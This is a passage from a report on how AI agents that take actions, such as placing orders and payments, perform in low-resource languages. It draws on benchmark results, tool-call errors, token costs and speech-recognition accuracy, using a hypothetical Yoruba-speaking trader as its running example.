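Changing only the language of the conversation barely lowered the agent's success rate. This suggests that a Thai customer of a company that keeps its records in English would get nearly the same service as an English speaker. Success dropped when the agent also had to work with local rules and records, ranging from 0.45 in Thai to 0.58 in Mandarin. A test that translates only the user's request could therefore miss most of this drop.

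The result for tools is much less certain, because only two models were tested in this setting and three in the others. The three models scored 0.75, 0.66 and 0.45 in English, so the English average for two of them could be from 0.56 to 0.71, depending on which model was missing. Translating the tool descriptions may therefore have lowered the average score by almost nothing or by as much as about 0.15. The fall from 0.62 to 0.51 is more certain because both figures come from the same three models.

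For each of the five languages, at least one native speaker reviewed between 167 and 254 pieces of translated text. Across all 1,004 pieces, they found four major errors, meaning errors that could change the right action or result. One Indonesian translation confused a gift card with a credit card. All five translations passed a statistical threshold that would nearly always reject a translation with major errors in at least 5% of its pieces.

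A separate automatic check found that in 2,849 of 14,890 order items (19%), the product's name didn't match its name in the shop's catalogue. Readers of individual sentences could easily miss these mismatches because each name might read well by itself. Nguyen and colleagues corrected the mismatches in a later release, but their published scores come from the uncorrected version.

The mismatches probably don't explain most of the decline. Vietnamese had the most mismatches, yet agents solved 91% of its shop tasks at least once in nine tries, the highest share of the five languages. Nguyen and colleagues examined 16 cases that agents had solved in English but never in the local language, and attributed most of these failures to agents leaving out a step. But those cases all appear to come from the phone company tasks, and the gaps were larger in the shop tasks.

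The simulated customers also made more mistakes in localized tests. An AI judge found critical customer errors in 21% of English runs and in 23% to 31% of fully localized runs. Some of the agent's apparent weakness in Thai may therefore come from the model playing the customer.

The wrapper around the tools also makes the test more forgiving than some real products. If an agent fills in a value in Thai, the wrapper converts it to the English value the software needs. This keeps the comparison fair, but a real payment system may reject the Thai value.

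English scores were still a partial guide to performance in other languages. Across the three models and three businesses, their correlation with single-attempt success in those languages was 0.90 to 0.96. For consistency, the correlation was 0.88 with Mandarin but only 0.49 with Thai. These correlations are based on nine data points per language. A provider might reasonably use an English test to choose between models, but not to predict whether the chosen model will work consistently in Thai.

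### Tests built in the local language

A translated test keeps the original tasks even when local people would never ask for them. For *WorldBench*, Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead built separate tasks for eight cultures in seven languages: English (American and British), Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, French, German and Chinese. The agents act on office files, emails and calendars. One task concerns a pharmacy stock manager in Cardiff, and another concerns a coordinator in Lyon who has to check a carer's mileage claim.

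WorldBench is only partly locally written. People wrote 640 seed tasks, and an automated process used them to generate between 1,200 and 1,440 more. Reviewers born and living in each country then judged whether the tasks were realistic and solvable, and the final set has 1,600. This method requires less human writing than producing every task by hand, but it depends on a model that can invent plausible tasks in the language. None of WorldBench's seven languages is low-resource, so it offers no evidence that the method would work in Yoruba.

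An agent passes only if it completes the task and leaves every unrelated file untouched. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the nine models tested, passed 49.2% of the time. It completed 59.3% of the tasks, so in about one task in ten it did the job but also changed an unrelated file. A shop test for Amina could use the same rule and fail an assistant that orders the cloth but also changes another supplier's details.

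The tasks also exposed mistakes with local conventions. Among the failures that Ranaldi and colleagues inspected by hand, agents used the wrong country's date or number format in 21.4% of the non-English cases and 6.8% of the English ones. In the Lyon task, an agent must write 42,56 euros, with a comma, and fails if it writes 42.56. This is strict, since a French reader would understand either version. But "1.250" means one thousand two hundred and fifty in Italian and one and a quarter in English, so payment software could act on the wrong amount.

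Using local tasks makes scores harder to compare between languages. Gemini scored 58.4% in American English and 38.6% in Chinese, but the tasks were different. Ranaldi and colleagues balanced the topics and the number of steps, and they still warn against attributing the gap to language alone.

### Datasets for low-resource languages

Most ready-made test material in low-resource languages measures whether a model can answer questions or translate. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) uses several of the main datasets. It comes from Masakhane, a research community that works on African languages.

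| Dataset | What the model has to do | Languages | Use in testing Amina's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES-200 | Translate sentences | 200, including 57 African | Shows whether the model can write a summary in Yoruba |
| SIB-200 | Identify the topic of a text | About 200 | Very little |
| Belebele | Answer questions about a passage | 122 | Shows whether the model can find a stated fact, such as a price |
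| AfroBench-Lite | Seven tasks, including recognising a request, maths and translation | 14 African, including Yoruba | Shows whether the model can tell an order from a question |
| SEA-HELM | Tasks on language, culture and safety | Southeast Asian | None in Yoruba, but a model for a regional test |

FLORES-200, SIB-200 and Belebele share much of their text, so good scores on all three are not independent evidence. Errors also carry over from one to another. Azime and colleagues blame known faults in the FLORES data for some of the low translation scores in Yoruba.

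AfroBench-Lite gives the most detail on African languages, though its published scores come from older models. GPT-4.1 recognised what a person wanted 84.4% of the time in the African languages and 87.8% in English. In maths it scored 59.9% in the African languages and 82.4% in English. These results suggest that a model might understand Amina's request and still get the total wrong, which is a good reason to let ordinary software do the arithmetic.

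FLORES-200, SIB-200 and Belebele also cover South Asian languages. Samiksha, the test suite written with community health workers, covers Indian health advice. Tests of agents' actions are available in a few Indian languages. BabelArena includes Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Eastern Panjabi, and both GAIA adaptations include Hindi. MASSIVE-Agents covers 52 languages, but Nguyen and colleagues point out that it tests only single tool calls, with no conversation and no changing database.

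### Which African languages are ready

Azime and colleagues sort African languages by how ready they are for inclusion in AI safety benchmarks. They consider how much online text exists in a language, how well models translate into it, how many people speak it, and whether it is spoken in a country with a national AI policy.

| Level | Languages |
|---|---|
| Fully ready (15) | Afrikaans, Amharic, Egyptian Arabic, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Nigerian Pidgin, Northern Sotho, Nyanja, Shona, Somali, Southern Sotho, Swahili, Yoruba, Zulu |
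| Mostly ready (10) | Bemba, Rundi, Swati, Tsonga, Tswana, Tumbuka, Tunisian Arabic, Twi, West Central Oromo, Xhosa |
| Emerging (33) | Bambara, Ewe, Ganda, Kikuyu, Lingala, Tigrinya, Wolof and 26 others |
| Foundational support needed | Every African language outside FLORES-200 except Nigerian Pidgin |

"Fully ready" means that researchers have enough to start building a safety test, not that an assistant in the language is safe. The levels are based only on measurements of models that answer or translate, not agents. Yoruba is in the top group, but none of the agent tests described above includes it.

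The bottom group contains most of Africa's more than 2,000 languages, and a language falls into it if one dataset leaves it out. This rule is practical because nobody can compare a language with others without common test data. But a funder who reads the levels as a list of priorities would send more money to the languages that already have the most.

### An order for testing before release

A provider planning to offer Amina's assistant could start with the cheapest tests and stop as soon as one gives a bad enough result.

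1. **Run the existing Yoruba datasets.** A model that cannot recognise a request or write a clear sentence in Yoruba isn't ready for anything harder. A good score justifies only the next test, because none of these datasets involves placing an order.
2. **Run an agent test in English, several times per task.** If the agent often pays the wrong amount in English, there is little point in paying translators. Success here says little about how consistent it will be in Yoruba.
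3. **Translate that test in stages.** Changing the conversation first, and then the catalogue and rules, helps to show where the trouble starts. Yoruba speakers should check names, amounts and expected answers before style, and read every task that the agent never completes. This test can measure a gap with English, but it cannot reveal needs that the English authors never thought of.
4. **Ask traders to write new tasks.** These should include credit, bargaining and part payment, and the checker should confirm that nothing else in the account has changed. The results will show how the agent handles local work, without a clean comparison with English.
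5. **Let traders place orders through a practice account that moves no money.** This is the only one of the five tests that replaces the simulated customer with real ones.

If an agent only gives advice and never handles money, the provider could reasonably release it to a small group of users after it passes the first step and a locally written set of questions. For payments, the number of test orders matters as well as their quality. If 300 varied orders produce no wrong payments, the provider can be about 95% confident that the true rate of wrong payments is below 1%, as long as the test orders resemble the ones customers will make. Running 30 orders ten times each gives much less assurance, because an agent's failures tend to cluster in the same few tasks.

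## How agents fail when the request is not in English

A provider can tell from a low score in Hindi or Tamil that something is wrong, but the fix depends on which step failed. The evidence in this section covers either agents that take actions or single tool calls, and all of it comes from tests in which no customer's money moved.

### The right tool with a value in the wrong language

In argument language mismatch, an agent understands the request and picks the right tool, but fills in a value in the user's language instead of the one the tool needs. Suppose a trader in Delhi asks in Hindi for blue cloth, and her supplier's catalogue lists colours in English. The agent should write `search_products(item="cloth", colour="blue")`. Instead it writes `search_products(item="cloth", colour="नीला")`, using the correct Hindi word for blue, and the search finds nothing.

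*Lost in Execution* (Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues, 2026) introduces MLCL, a test designed to separate this error from misunderstanding. It uses 200 single-request tasks from an established English test of tool calls. GPT-5 translated the requests into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, a language of south-eastern Nigeria, and team members who speak those languages checked the translations. Everything on the software side stayed in English, including the values the tools accept.

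Each request exists in the original English, in a full translation, and in a partial translation that leaves the words needed for the tool call in English. If an agent fails on the full Hindi translation, for example, but succeeds on the partial one, it understood the Hindi, and its error was in the values it passed to the tool.

Luo and colleagues tested 13 models, from small open ones to GPT-5. Fully translated requests caused many more failures than English ones in all three languages, mostly because models copied words from the request into the tool call without translating them. With partly translated requests, several models made far fewer errors, and some did as well as in English or better. This is encouraging for people who mix languages when they trade, because a Hindi speaker who happens to use the English word "blue" avoids the copying problem.

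MLCL probably overstates how often a customer would notice a fault. It counts a call as correct only if every value exactly matches the answer key, so an agent that asks for a "large bed" fails when the key has "queen-size bed". Errors also rose substantially when Luo and colleagues kept the requests in English and only reworded them. The agent also gets one attempt and never sees the tool's reply. In a real service, an empty search result might prompt it to try again with an English word.

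Agents can also make the opposite error, writing values in English when the software expects the customer's language. Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) examined this error in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, a study from Amazon. For example, a Spanish speaker asks to add *pan sin gluten* to an order, and the agent writes `add_item(item="gluten-free bread")`, which a Spanish shop's system may not recognise. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with no extra training chose the right tool in 91% of turns, but chose the right tool and put the values in Spanish in only 52%. Chauhan and colleagues deliberately selected 832 turns in which this error could arise or already had, so the 52% is not an estimate of everyday performance.

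Together, the two studies show that a single rule such as "always write values in English" would not work, so a developer has to specify the language for each argument separately. Amina's order, for example, could need an English colour for the catalogue, the code `NGN` for the currency, and her supplier's name exactly as she saved it in Yoruba.

### Why Igbo produced fewer mismatches

Argument language mismatch was most common in Chinese, less common in Hindi and rarest in Igbo. Luo and colleagues conclude that models readily reuse words from languages they were heavily trained on, but seldom reuse Igbo words. A model trained on little Igbo can probably produce the English value more easily than the Igbo one. If most of a model's errors in Chinese are copied words, it can make fewer errors overall in Igbo, even though it is far better at Chinese.

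The Igbo errors that remained were more often misunderstandings, which can be more dangerous. In one invented example, a Chinese request for a week's weather in Beijing produces `get_weather(location="北京", days=7)`, and the software rejects the Chinese characters. In another, an Igbo request for a week's weather in Enugu produces `get_weather(location="Lagos", days=1)`, which runs without an error but returns the wrong forecast. If these calls were payments, the first would move no money, while the second would send it to the wrong person. MLCL counts both as failures, although it sorts them by severity.

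### Whole tasks in 23 languages

An agent makes many calls to complete an order, and after a bad call it can recover or make things worse. Kuang and colleagues measured this by running five models three times on each of BabelArena's 699 tasks in each of its 23 languages. They grouped the languages by how well resourced they are for language models. The high-resource group has seven languages, including English. The low-resource group has Belarusian, Burmese, Eastern Panjabi, Kazakh, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Telugu.

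In each cell below, the first figure is for high-resource languages and the second for low-resource ones.

| Model | Succeeds on a single attempt (pass^1) | Succeeds on all three (pass^3) | Keeps to the user's language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3% → 44.8% | 34.3% → 29.6% | 90.4% → 86.7% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.2% → 44.7% | 34.3% → 29.4% | 94.5% → 81.7% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 45.8% → 40.1% | 32.4% → 27.6% | 89.0% → 84.9% |
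| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% → 36.8% | 26.3% → 21.9% | 98.8% → 89.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% → 36.4% | 27.4% → 21.0% | 98.6% → 83.8% |

Every model did worse in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, by 5.7 to 9.5 points on a single attempt, with medium-resource languages in between. Some of that drop may come from the translations, which scored slightly lower for quality in low-resource languages. The choice of model mattered about as much as the language. Claude Opus 4.8 did nearly as well in low-resource languages such as Tamil and Lao as three of the other models did in high-resource ones.

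The low overall success rate is more worrying than the gap between languages. Even the best models failed more than half of the tasks in low-resource languages on a given attempt, and they completed fewer than a third of those tasks three times in a row. Claude's success rate across all languages ranged from 36% on long planning problems to 63% on customer service. Many of the tasks are harder than reordering cloth, but a trader would not trust her payments to an assistant that succeeds 63% of the time.

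Older results were much worse. In MASSIVE-Agents (2025), which tests single tool calls, the top model scored 57.37% in English and 6.81% in Amharic, the main working language of Ethiopia's federal government. In BabelArena, the five models' success rates in low-resource languages were 79% to 88% of their rates in high-resource ones. Models have clearly improved, but this comparison overstates the improvement because BabelArena's low-resource score averages eight languages, none of them African, while the MASSIVE-Agents figure is for one very hard language under different scoring. A provider in Addis Ababa would need a new Amharic test to know how much performance in that language has changed.

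### Empty searches and loops

Kuang and colleagues took 1,600 failed runs from one part of BabelArena, split equally among English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil, and had a model label the main error in each. For every model tested, about half of the failures were wrong or incomplete results. In Thai and Tamil, a larger share came from misused tools and from loops, in which the agent repeats a step without making progress.

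In BabelArena, straightforward language errors, such as a value in the wrong language, were the main cause of only 3% to 5% of each model's failures. In MLCL, such values were the largest problem. The results may differ because BabelArena's catalogues are in the user's language, so a word copied from the request is often the right one, and because its agents see each tool's reply and can try again. Each failed run also gets only one main label, so a mismatch that sends the agent into a loop may be counted as a loop.

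In BabelArena's shopping tasks, the agent has to search a translated catalogue with a search engine that matches words, not meanings. In one Telugu task, Qwen 3.8 Max began with English phrases, as if searching for "running shoes" in a shop labelled entirely in Telugu. The search found nothing, so the agent reworded the phrase and tried again. Of its 158 searches, 126 returned no results. Telugu phrases finally worked at around the 160th tool call, and the agent ended up with the same four products as in English, but it made 201 tool calls compared with 25 in English.

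The Telugu order was an extreme case of a common pattern. Depending on the model, 54% to 69% of product searches in low-resource languages found nothing, compared with 6% to 17% in English. Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 30 searches per task in these languages and six in English. Both runs of the Telugu task count as successes, so a pass rate doesn't show the difference. Many providers would also limit how many calls an agent can make on one order, and the Telugu order would have failed under a limit of 50.

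A better search engine would probably help more here than a better model. If the shop's search accepted several names for each product, in both languages and with common misspellings, the agent could find the cloth on the first try.

### One action too many, or one too few

An agent can also find the right records and then act on them the wrong number of times. In OmnilingualGAIA2, Caciolai and colleagues gave agents 640 tasks on a simulated phone in English and ten other languages. One task was to delete "my contact from the US" from a phone that held two American contacts. In English, Claude Opus 4.7 noticed that the user had mentioned one person, and asked which. In Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian, where the noun has the same form for one contact or several, it saw no conflict and made two calls in a row:

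1. `delete_contact(name="first American contact")`
2. `delete_contact(name="second American contact")`

Caciolai and colleagues classify this as a translation fault because the translated request had lost the clue that it meant only one person. But a native speaker could easily phrase the request the same way. Yoruba nouns don't change form in the plural either. If Amina says "pay my supplier in Lagos" and has two suppliers there, an agent that also reads the phrase as plural would pay both. The application can prevent this by stopping to ask whenever a payment or deletion request matches more than one record.

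Much of the increase in failures outside English comes from agents making the wrong number of tool calls. Claude's failure rate rose by 17.0 points in other languages, and Caciolai and colleagues attribute 10.6 of those points to this error and 6.2 to faulty written replies. Failures on quantities, such as how many emails the agent retrieved, rose by only 0.04 points. GPT-5.4 and the open model Kimi 2.6 showed the same pattern.

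The grading is strict, and some of these failures would do no harm on a phone. For example, an agent fails if it leaves one guest off a calendar event, then deletes the event and creates it again correctly, because it made more changes than the answer key allows. Strict grading suits payments better, because sending the right amount after the wrong one doesn't reverse the first payment.

Agents also left steps undone. In one Spanish run, Claude noted in its reasoning that it had to save some apartments to a list, but it never saved them. Across the tasks it failed outside English, it made about 11 fewer tool calls than in English, which suggests it stopped too early. GPT-5.4 made 22% more calls outside English, and 41% more in Hindi, but the extra calls did not predict which tasks it would fail. Outside English, all three agents used a larger share of their calls to look things up and a smaller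 share to make changes.

Claude can do the work in Hindi, but not dependably. On tasks that require a series of changes, it succeeded at least once in three attempts on 88.1% of tasks in English and 77.5% in Hindi. It succeeded all three times on 69.4% in English and 30.0% in Hindi. Hindi is far from the hardest case, and none of the ten languages is low-resource. Translation faults account for about a third of Claude's overall gap, but even allowing for that, a provider who looked only at the best of three attempts would badly overestimate how dependable the agent is for a Hindi-speaking customer.

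### Replies that slip into English

An agent may complete an order and still leave its user unable to tell what happened. Kuang and colleagues had a model check whether everything the agent wrote for the user stayed in the user's language. In low-resource languages, between 10% and 18% of runs contained at least one passage in another language, depending on the agent's model. They examined 2,000 runs with such slips and found that 91% of the switches were into English.

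Many of the switches into English were minor. Before calling a tool, an agent working in another language often wrote something like "Let me check the weather now" and then carried on correctly. The check fails a whole run if it contains one such passage, so these figures do not mean that one user in six received an answer she couldn't read. The switches were most frequent in long planning tasks, where the agent had to produce a plan in a fixed format with English labels.

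An English remark before a search does Amina little harm, but she has to be able to understand the message asking her to confirm a payment. The application can build that message from a Yoruba template, filling in the supplier, quantity and price from the tool call. The model then doesn't have to write the message, and the summary will match the payment about to be sent.

### What the extra tokens cost

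Models usually split a Tamil or Burmese word into more tokens than its English equivalent, which raises the cost of using them. On everyday service tasks, agents used 1.69 to 2.06 times as many input tokens in low-resource languages as in English, and 1.15 to 1.66 times as many output tokens, though the number of turns barely changed. Kuang and colleagues found the extra tokens even when they compared successful runs with identical numbers of turns and tool calls, so extra steps cannot explain them. Much of the input is fixed text, such as instructions and tool descriptions, which the model receives again at every turn.

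The effect on the bill depends on how a provider's spending divides between input and output. If *w* is the share that goes on input in English, then:

bill relative to English = *w* × input ratio + (1 − *w*) × output ratio

For Claude Opus 4.8, the ratios are 2.06 for input and 1.66 for output. If input makes up 80% of the English bill, the low-resource bill is 0.8 × 2.06 + 0.2 × 1.66, or about 1.98 times as high. Under the same assumption, the bill for the other four models is 1.7 to 1.9 times as high. Discounts for repeated text would change the shares, but without them the result must lie between a model's two ratios.

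Failures raise the cost further. Claude's success rate falls from 51.3% in high-resource languages to 44.8% in low-resource ones, so each completed task costs roughly 2.3 times as much. That figure is approximate because the token counts come from only one part of BabelArena. It is also an average over eight languages, so some probably cost more.

A few extra cents hardly matter on a ₦60,000 cloth order, but they matter more to a service whose customers mostly send small sums and ask several questions first. The extra tokens don't use up Amina's mobile data, since the model runs on the provider's servers, but they may lead to a fee or a lower limit on her free use.

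Kuang and colleagues counted tokens and turns, not seconds, so these delays are estimates. Models write one token at a time and read input much faster, so a set of replies that takes ten seconds to write in English would take about 12 to 17 seconds in a low-resource language. Repeated searches add far more time. The Telugu shopping task took 64 turns and the English one took nine. At an assumed five seconds per turn, the customer would have waited more than five minutes instead of 45 seconds, and Amina's connection could easily drop in that time.

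Longer text can also make a task fail. Caciolai and colleagues first ran the open models with a limit of 131,000 tokens of text at a time. Up to 44% of Hindi runs and 34% of Japanese runs hit that limit, and the team had to rescore the affected failures with a higher one. A provider that sets a smaller limit to save money might never learn why its Hindi customers' longer orders keep stopping partway through.

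### Services from outside the large markets

The tests so far use invented shops and phones. Real local services add other problems, including missing documentation and servers that stop responding. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, collected 49,937 real online services and tested them every week while building the dataset. Only 3,571 (about 7%) were stable and usable. These services come from 40 countries, but nearly two-thirds are global services such as translation or world weather, mostly from American companies. China and the United States supply 62% of the rest.

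The 17,540 tasks are just as uneven. English accounts for 69% of them, and Chinese for two-thirds of the rest. There are 29 tasks in Swahili, 22 in Xhosa, eight in Kinyarwanda, two in Zulu and none in Yoruba. Latin has more tasks than Kinyarwanda and Zulu combined. One reason may be that a model wrote each request in the language of the service's home country, which for a Nigerian service would probably be English.

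None of the services needs an access key, so others can easily use the dataset, but an agent can only do things like look up an exchange rate, not move anyone's money. The results are therefore better evidence of how agents give advice than of how they act for users, and they come from models of the GPT-4o generation. GPT-4o, the best of the 24 models that Zhang and Zhu tested, scored 89% for choosing tools and 82% for filling in their arguments. More than half of its argument errors were wrong values, and the rest were missing or extra ones.

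### Remedies for faulty tool calls

The simplest remedy is to add a line to the prompt telling the model to write all values in English. When Luo and colleagues did this, mismatches became less frequent but remained common. Some models followed the instruction better than others. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the larger model followed it much better than the smaller one.

Translating the request into English first worked better for Chinese and Hindi. The agent then never sees the original. But translation can change a word that the software needs unchanged, and Luo and colleagues found that new errors of this kind replaced some of the old ones. Names are especially prone to this. Ayọ̀ is a common Yoruba name that also means "joy", and if it is translated, the agent may find no supplier called Joy in Amina's contacts.

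For Igbo, translating first helped little and sometimes made things worse. Few of the errors were mismatches, and Luo and colleagues used the same model for translation and tool calling so that translation skill wouldn't confound the comparison. If that model misunderstands an Igbo sentence, it will probably misunderstand it while translating too. The results don't show whether a separate system built for Igbo translation would do better, but a provider could test that with little effort.

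**Converting the values before the call** means translating only what the agent has filled in, not the whole request. The colour नीला becomes "blue", and the search works. This was generally less effective than translating the whole request because the converter lacks context. For example, the Hindi word *kal* means both "yesterday" and "tomorrow". A converter that receives only `date="कल"` has to guess which is meant, although the full sentence would have made it clear.

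None of the three methods brought Chinese or Hindi up to the level of English. All three rely on a model to produce the exact word, which is unnecessary for many arguments. An application can instead keep a fixed list of the colours, products and suppliers it accepts, with their names in each language. It can convert a known word to a product code, and return the list to the agent when a word is unknown. The wrapper in SEATauBench already converts local values in a similar way. Lists cannot cover free text such as a delivery note, but they can cover nearly all the values that decide where Amina's money goes.

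**Fine-tuning** changes the model itself by training it further on examples of the task. Chauhan and colleagues fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Spanish examples. The share of turns with values in the right language rose from 52% to 79%, and the share of completely correct calls from 32% to 67%. But the model's score on English maths problems fell from 70.8% to 62.2%.

Those gains were for tools similar to the ones in the training examples. With unfamiliar tools and a fixed amount of training, the share of turns in the right language rose only from 46% to 54%. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and is rewarded more for better ones, raised it to 70% and barely affected maths performance. But ordinary fine-tuning reached 74% in another comparison in the same paper, so when a developer stops training may matter as much as the method.

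Training in Spanish raised scores considerably in French and Italian, but the Dutch score fell from 55% to 53% after ordinary fine-tuning. If the habit does not transfer reliably between western European languages, a provider should not expect it to carry over to Yoruba without Yoruba examples. Zhang and Zhu's results also support training in more languages. On their non-English tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 54% for arguments before training, 80% after training on English examples alone, and 89% after training on all 29 languages. Some of that improvement probably came from learning the dataset's required format, and most of the non-English tasks are in Chinese.

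For Amina's assistant, fixed lists should come first because they are cheap and do not depend on the model. Fine-tuning makes more sense once the provider has several thousand real Yoruba requests to train on. If the agent misunderstands her, neither helps much, and the provider needs a better model.

### Whether stronger models will close the gap

There is a good case for just waiting for better models. In OmnilingualGAIA2, Claude Opus 4.7 kept 89% of its English success in the other ten languages, while a small open model, Qwen 3.6 35B, kept 67%. The progress since MASSIVE-Agents also supports waiting. Models newer than any in these tests are already available, and they probably make fewer of the mistakes described above.

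Caciolai and colleagues disagree, based on tests of four models of different sizes from the Qwen 3.5 family. The gap between English and the other languages was 8.1 points for the smallest model and 12.7 for the largest, so they conclude that scale does not close it. But the smallest model scored only about 18% in English, which left little room for a wide gap. Success in the other languages was about 55% of English success for the smallest model and 60% for the largest, so the relative gap hardly changed. Larger models did better in every language, with the largest gain in points in English. In a smaller trial, giving a model more time to reason did not close the gap either.

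Some errors also have little to do with a model's ability. In MLCL, GPT-5 and its two smaller versions all understood requests well but produced mismatches at similar rates, because a model can't tell from a Hindi sentence that a catalogue uses English colour names. A more capable model may guess the convention more often, but the developer already knows it and can write it down.

Waiting for better models also helps only if they reach the people whose languages are hardest for models, and the economics make that less likely. A provider that serves traders like Amina earns little on each order and pays nearly twice as much for tokens, so it has a stronger reason than most to choose a cheaper model. Cheaper models tend to lose more accuracy outside English. In OmnilingualGAIA2, moving from Claude to the small Qwen model lowered the success rate by 26 points in English and by an average of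 35 points in the other languages.

Fine-tuning can make up part of that difference. In Chauhan and colleagues' tests with unfamiliar tools, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model put its values in the right language 65% of the time, compared with 60% for a model more than four times its size without fine-tuning. A provider that cannot afford the best model could spend some of the savings on Yoruba training examples, and should then rerun its tests on the model customers will use.

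## What voice, noise and weak connections add

The tests described so far gave agents typed requests, but many people in low-resource settings would rather talk. Microsoft's researchers found that farmers in Kenya and India prefer to speak to an advice service in their own language. They also note that a Kenyan farmer may write in English but speak Kikuyu, so an agent that does well on typed requests may not have been tested in the language its users speak.

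### Counting misheard words

Researchers usually score speech recognition by word error rate, which compares the software's transcript with one that a person wrote:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose Amina says, in Yoruba, "Please order ten pieces of blue ankara from Tunde and pay him sixty thousand naira today," which is 16 words in English. One speech recogniser drops "please" and "of" and writes "peace" for "pieces", an error rate of 19%. Another makes only one error, writing "sixteen" for "sixty", a rate of 6%. Despite its higher error rate, the first transcript still produces the right order, but the second makes the agent pay Tunde ₦16,000 instead of ₦60,000.

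Someone reading the transcript might question the low price and check it, but an agent passes the amount to the payment tool, which accepts it because ₦16,000 is a valid sum.

Average error rates can easily hide misheard names. In one company's recordings of accented English conversation, only 24% to 28% of utterances contained a proper noun, according to *Beyond WER* (2026). If a quarter of utterances contain a one-word name and every utterance is ten words long, names make up 2.5% of all words, so mishearing every name would raise a recogniser's error rate by only 2.5 percentage points.

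Word error rate can also make a recogniser look worse than it is. *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages* (Chen, Adeleke and Downey, 2026) reports a word error rate of 79% for Yoruba but a character error rate of 31%. Yoruba uses tone to tell words apart (*ọkọ̀* is a vehicle and *ọkọ* a husband), and one wrong tone mark makes the whole word count as an error. A language model can often work out the right word from the rest of the sentence. For a payment service, the more useful measure is how often the supplier, quantity and amount all reach the tool correctly.

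### BFCL Audio

Salesforce's *BFCL Audio*, a 2025 project with the University of California, Berkeley, converted an established test of tool calling from typed requests to spoken ones. The team rewrote each request the way people talk, with hesitations and spelled-out names, and used speech generators to read it aloud. Agents that worked from a speech recogniser's transcript did about 10% to 20% worse than on typed requests, largely because they mishandled names and other exact values. Scores fell even more for agents that took in the audio directly.

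The 2026 paper *BFCL Audio* describes a test of about 6,200 tasks with added noise, accents and stumbles. Noise made every system worse, and even the best one's performance dropped by about 10%. In the worst mistakes, the assistant misheard a name or number and confidently carried on, for example by booking a flight to Boston for someone who had asked for Austin.

Salesforce's published examples are all in English, and neither description names another language. The results are good evidence that noise causes unnoticed errors in agents that take actions, but they can't show how many such errors to expect in Yoruba.

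The 2025 test lets an agent check a spelling or number before acting, without marking it down for asking. Salesforce argues that penalising such questions would encourage reckless tool calls. Checking seems to help. In *τ-Elicitation* (2026), a test of how well voice agents capture details from callers, validating each value and retrying the wrong ones raised the success rate from 64% to 82% on tasks with several values. Agents still struggled badly with some details, capturing phone numbers correctly in all three attempts 46.7% of the time and made-up names only 3.3% of the time. Paying a supplier Amina has already saved should therefore be much safer than adding a new one by voice.

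### Error rates in African and South Asian languages

Two studies tested speech recognition systems on natural speech. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) used conversations, podcasts and interviews in African languages. *Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) used unscripted phone conversations from 36,691 speakers, many of them on cheap phones with unstable connections. Both studies measured only recognition, so the results matter equally for assistants that give advice and those that act for the user.

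| Language | Lowest word error rate | System |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5.0% | Sarvam Audio |
| Bengali | 6.1% | Sarvam Audio |
| Kinyarwanda | 6.6% | Sahara-v2 |
| Swahili | 7.1% | Sahara-v2 |
| Tamil | 14.2% | Sarvam Audio |
| Bhojpuri | 18.4% | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Maithili | 24.7% | Indic Conformer |
| Amharic | 24.9% | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Hausa | 26.9% | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Yoruba | 27.1% | Sahara-v2 |
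| Igbo | 28.7% | Sahara-v2 |

The Indian figures look a little better partly because Bhogale and colleagues accepted alternative spellings. Sahara-v2 comes from Intron Health, where Awobade and colleagues work. In Yoruba, though, Gemini 3 Flash was close behind at 29.6%.

As a rough guide, suppose four words in an order matter and the recogniser gets each wrong at the average rate, independently of the others. It would get all four right 81% of the time in Hindi (0.95⁴) and 28% of the time in Yoruba (0.729⁴). The true figure for Yoruba is probably higher, because errors cluster and an application can match a misheard supplier's name against Amina's contacts. It has no such list for amounts, but it can flag an amount that is far from the price of her last order.

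AfriVox-v2 doesn't yet provide a measured figure to replace that rough guide. Sahara-v2's error rate was 20.3% in sentences containing numbers and 23.1% in sentences containing names, but these rates count every word in the sentence, so they don't show how often the number or name itself was wrong.

Results are worse for many smaller languages. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 open models on 39 African languages, and the best had a median error rate of about a third. *WaxalNet* (Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, 2026) found an average error rate of 52.3% across 19 African languages for the best model that covered them all without extra training. A related model averaged 31.5% after fine-tuning, ranging from 11.2% in Luganda to 69.2% in Ikposo, a language of Togo.

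Speech recognition on the phone would save data and work offline, but Amina's phone has only 2GB of memory. The fine-tuned model with the lowest error rate needs 10.5GB, and a faster version still needs 3.2GB. The smallest model that Olufemi and colleagues fine-tuned would probably fit, but its average error rate was 44.8%, so for now her voice notes have to go to a server.

### Dialect, mixed speech and noise

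A single error rate for a language hides large differences between its speakers. Bhogale and colleagues found average error rates ranging from about 4% in one Indian district to 44% in another. Rates can be even higher for migrants, such as 55% to 65% for Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu. AfriVox-v2 gives one figure for all of Yoruba, so a provider in Ibadan would need to collect recordings from each dialect area it plans to serve.

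Many people also mix languages in one sentence. Amina, for example, may well say a price in English in the middle of a Yoruba sentence. *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026), a set of Hindi recordings from 102 districts, notes that current tests often contain too little mixed speech or spell it inconsistently. Voice of India allows for different spellings of English words in Indian scripts, but doesn't score mixed speech separately.

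Poor sound raised Gemini 3 Pro's error rate from 13.4% on the clearest quarter of the Indian recordings to 23.4% on the worst quarter. Bhogale and colleagues had already removed recordings with very low sound quality, so error rates could be even higher in a busy market. Amazon's recogniser also did worse on short utterances. Its error rate was 18.7% on clips under two seconds, about the time it takes to say "no, eight", compared with 10.5% on clips longer than five seconds.

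### Open speech datasets

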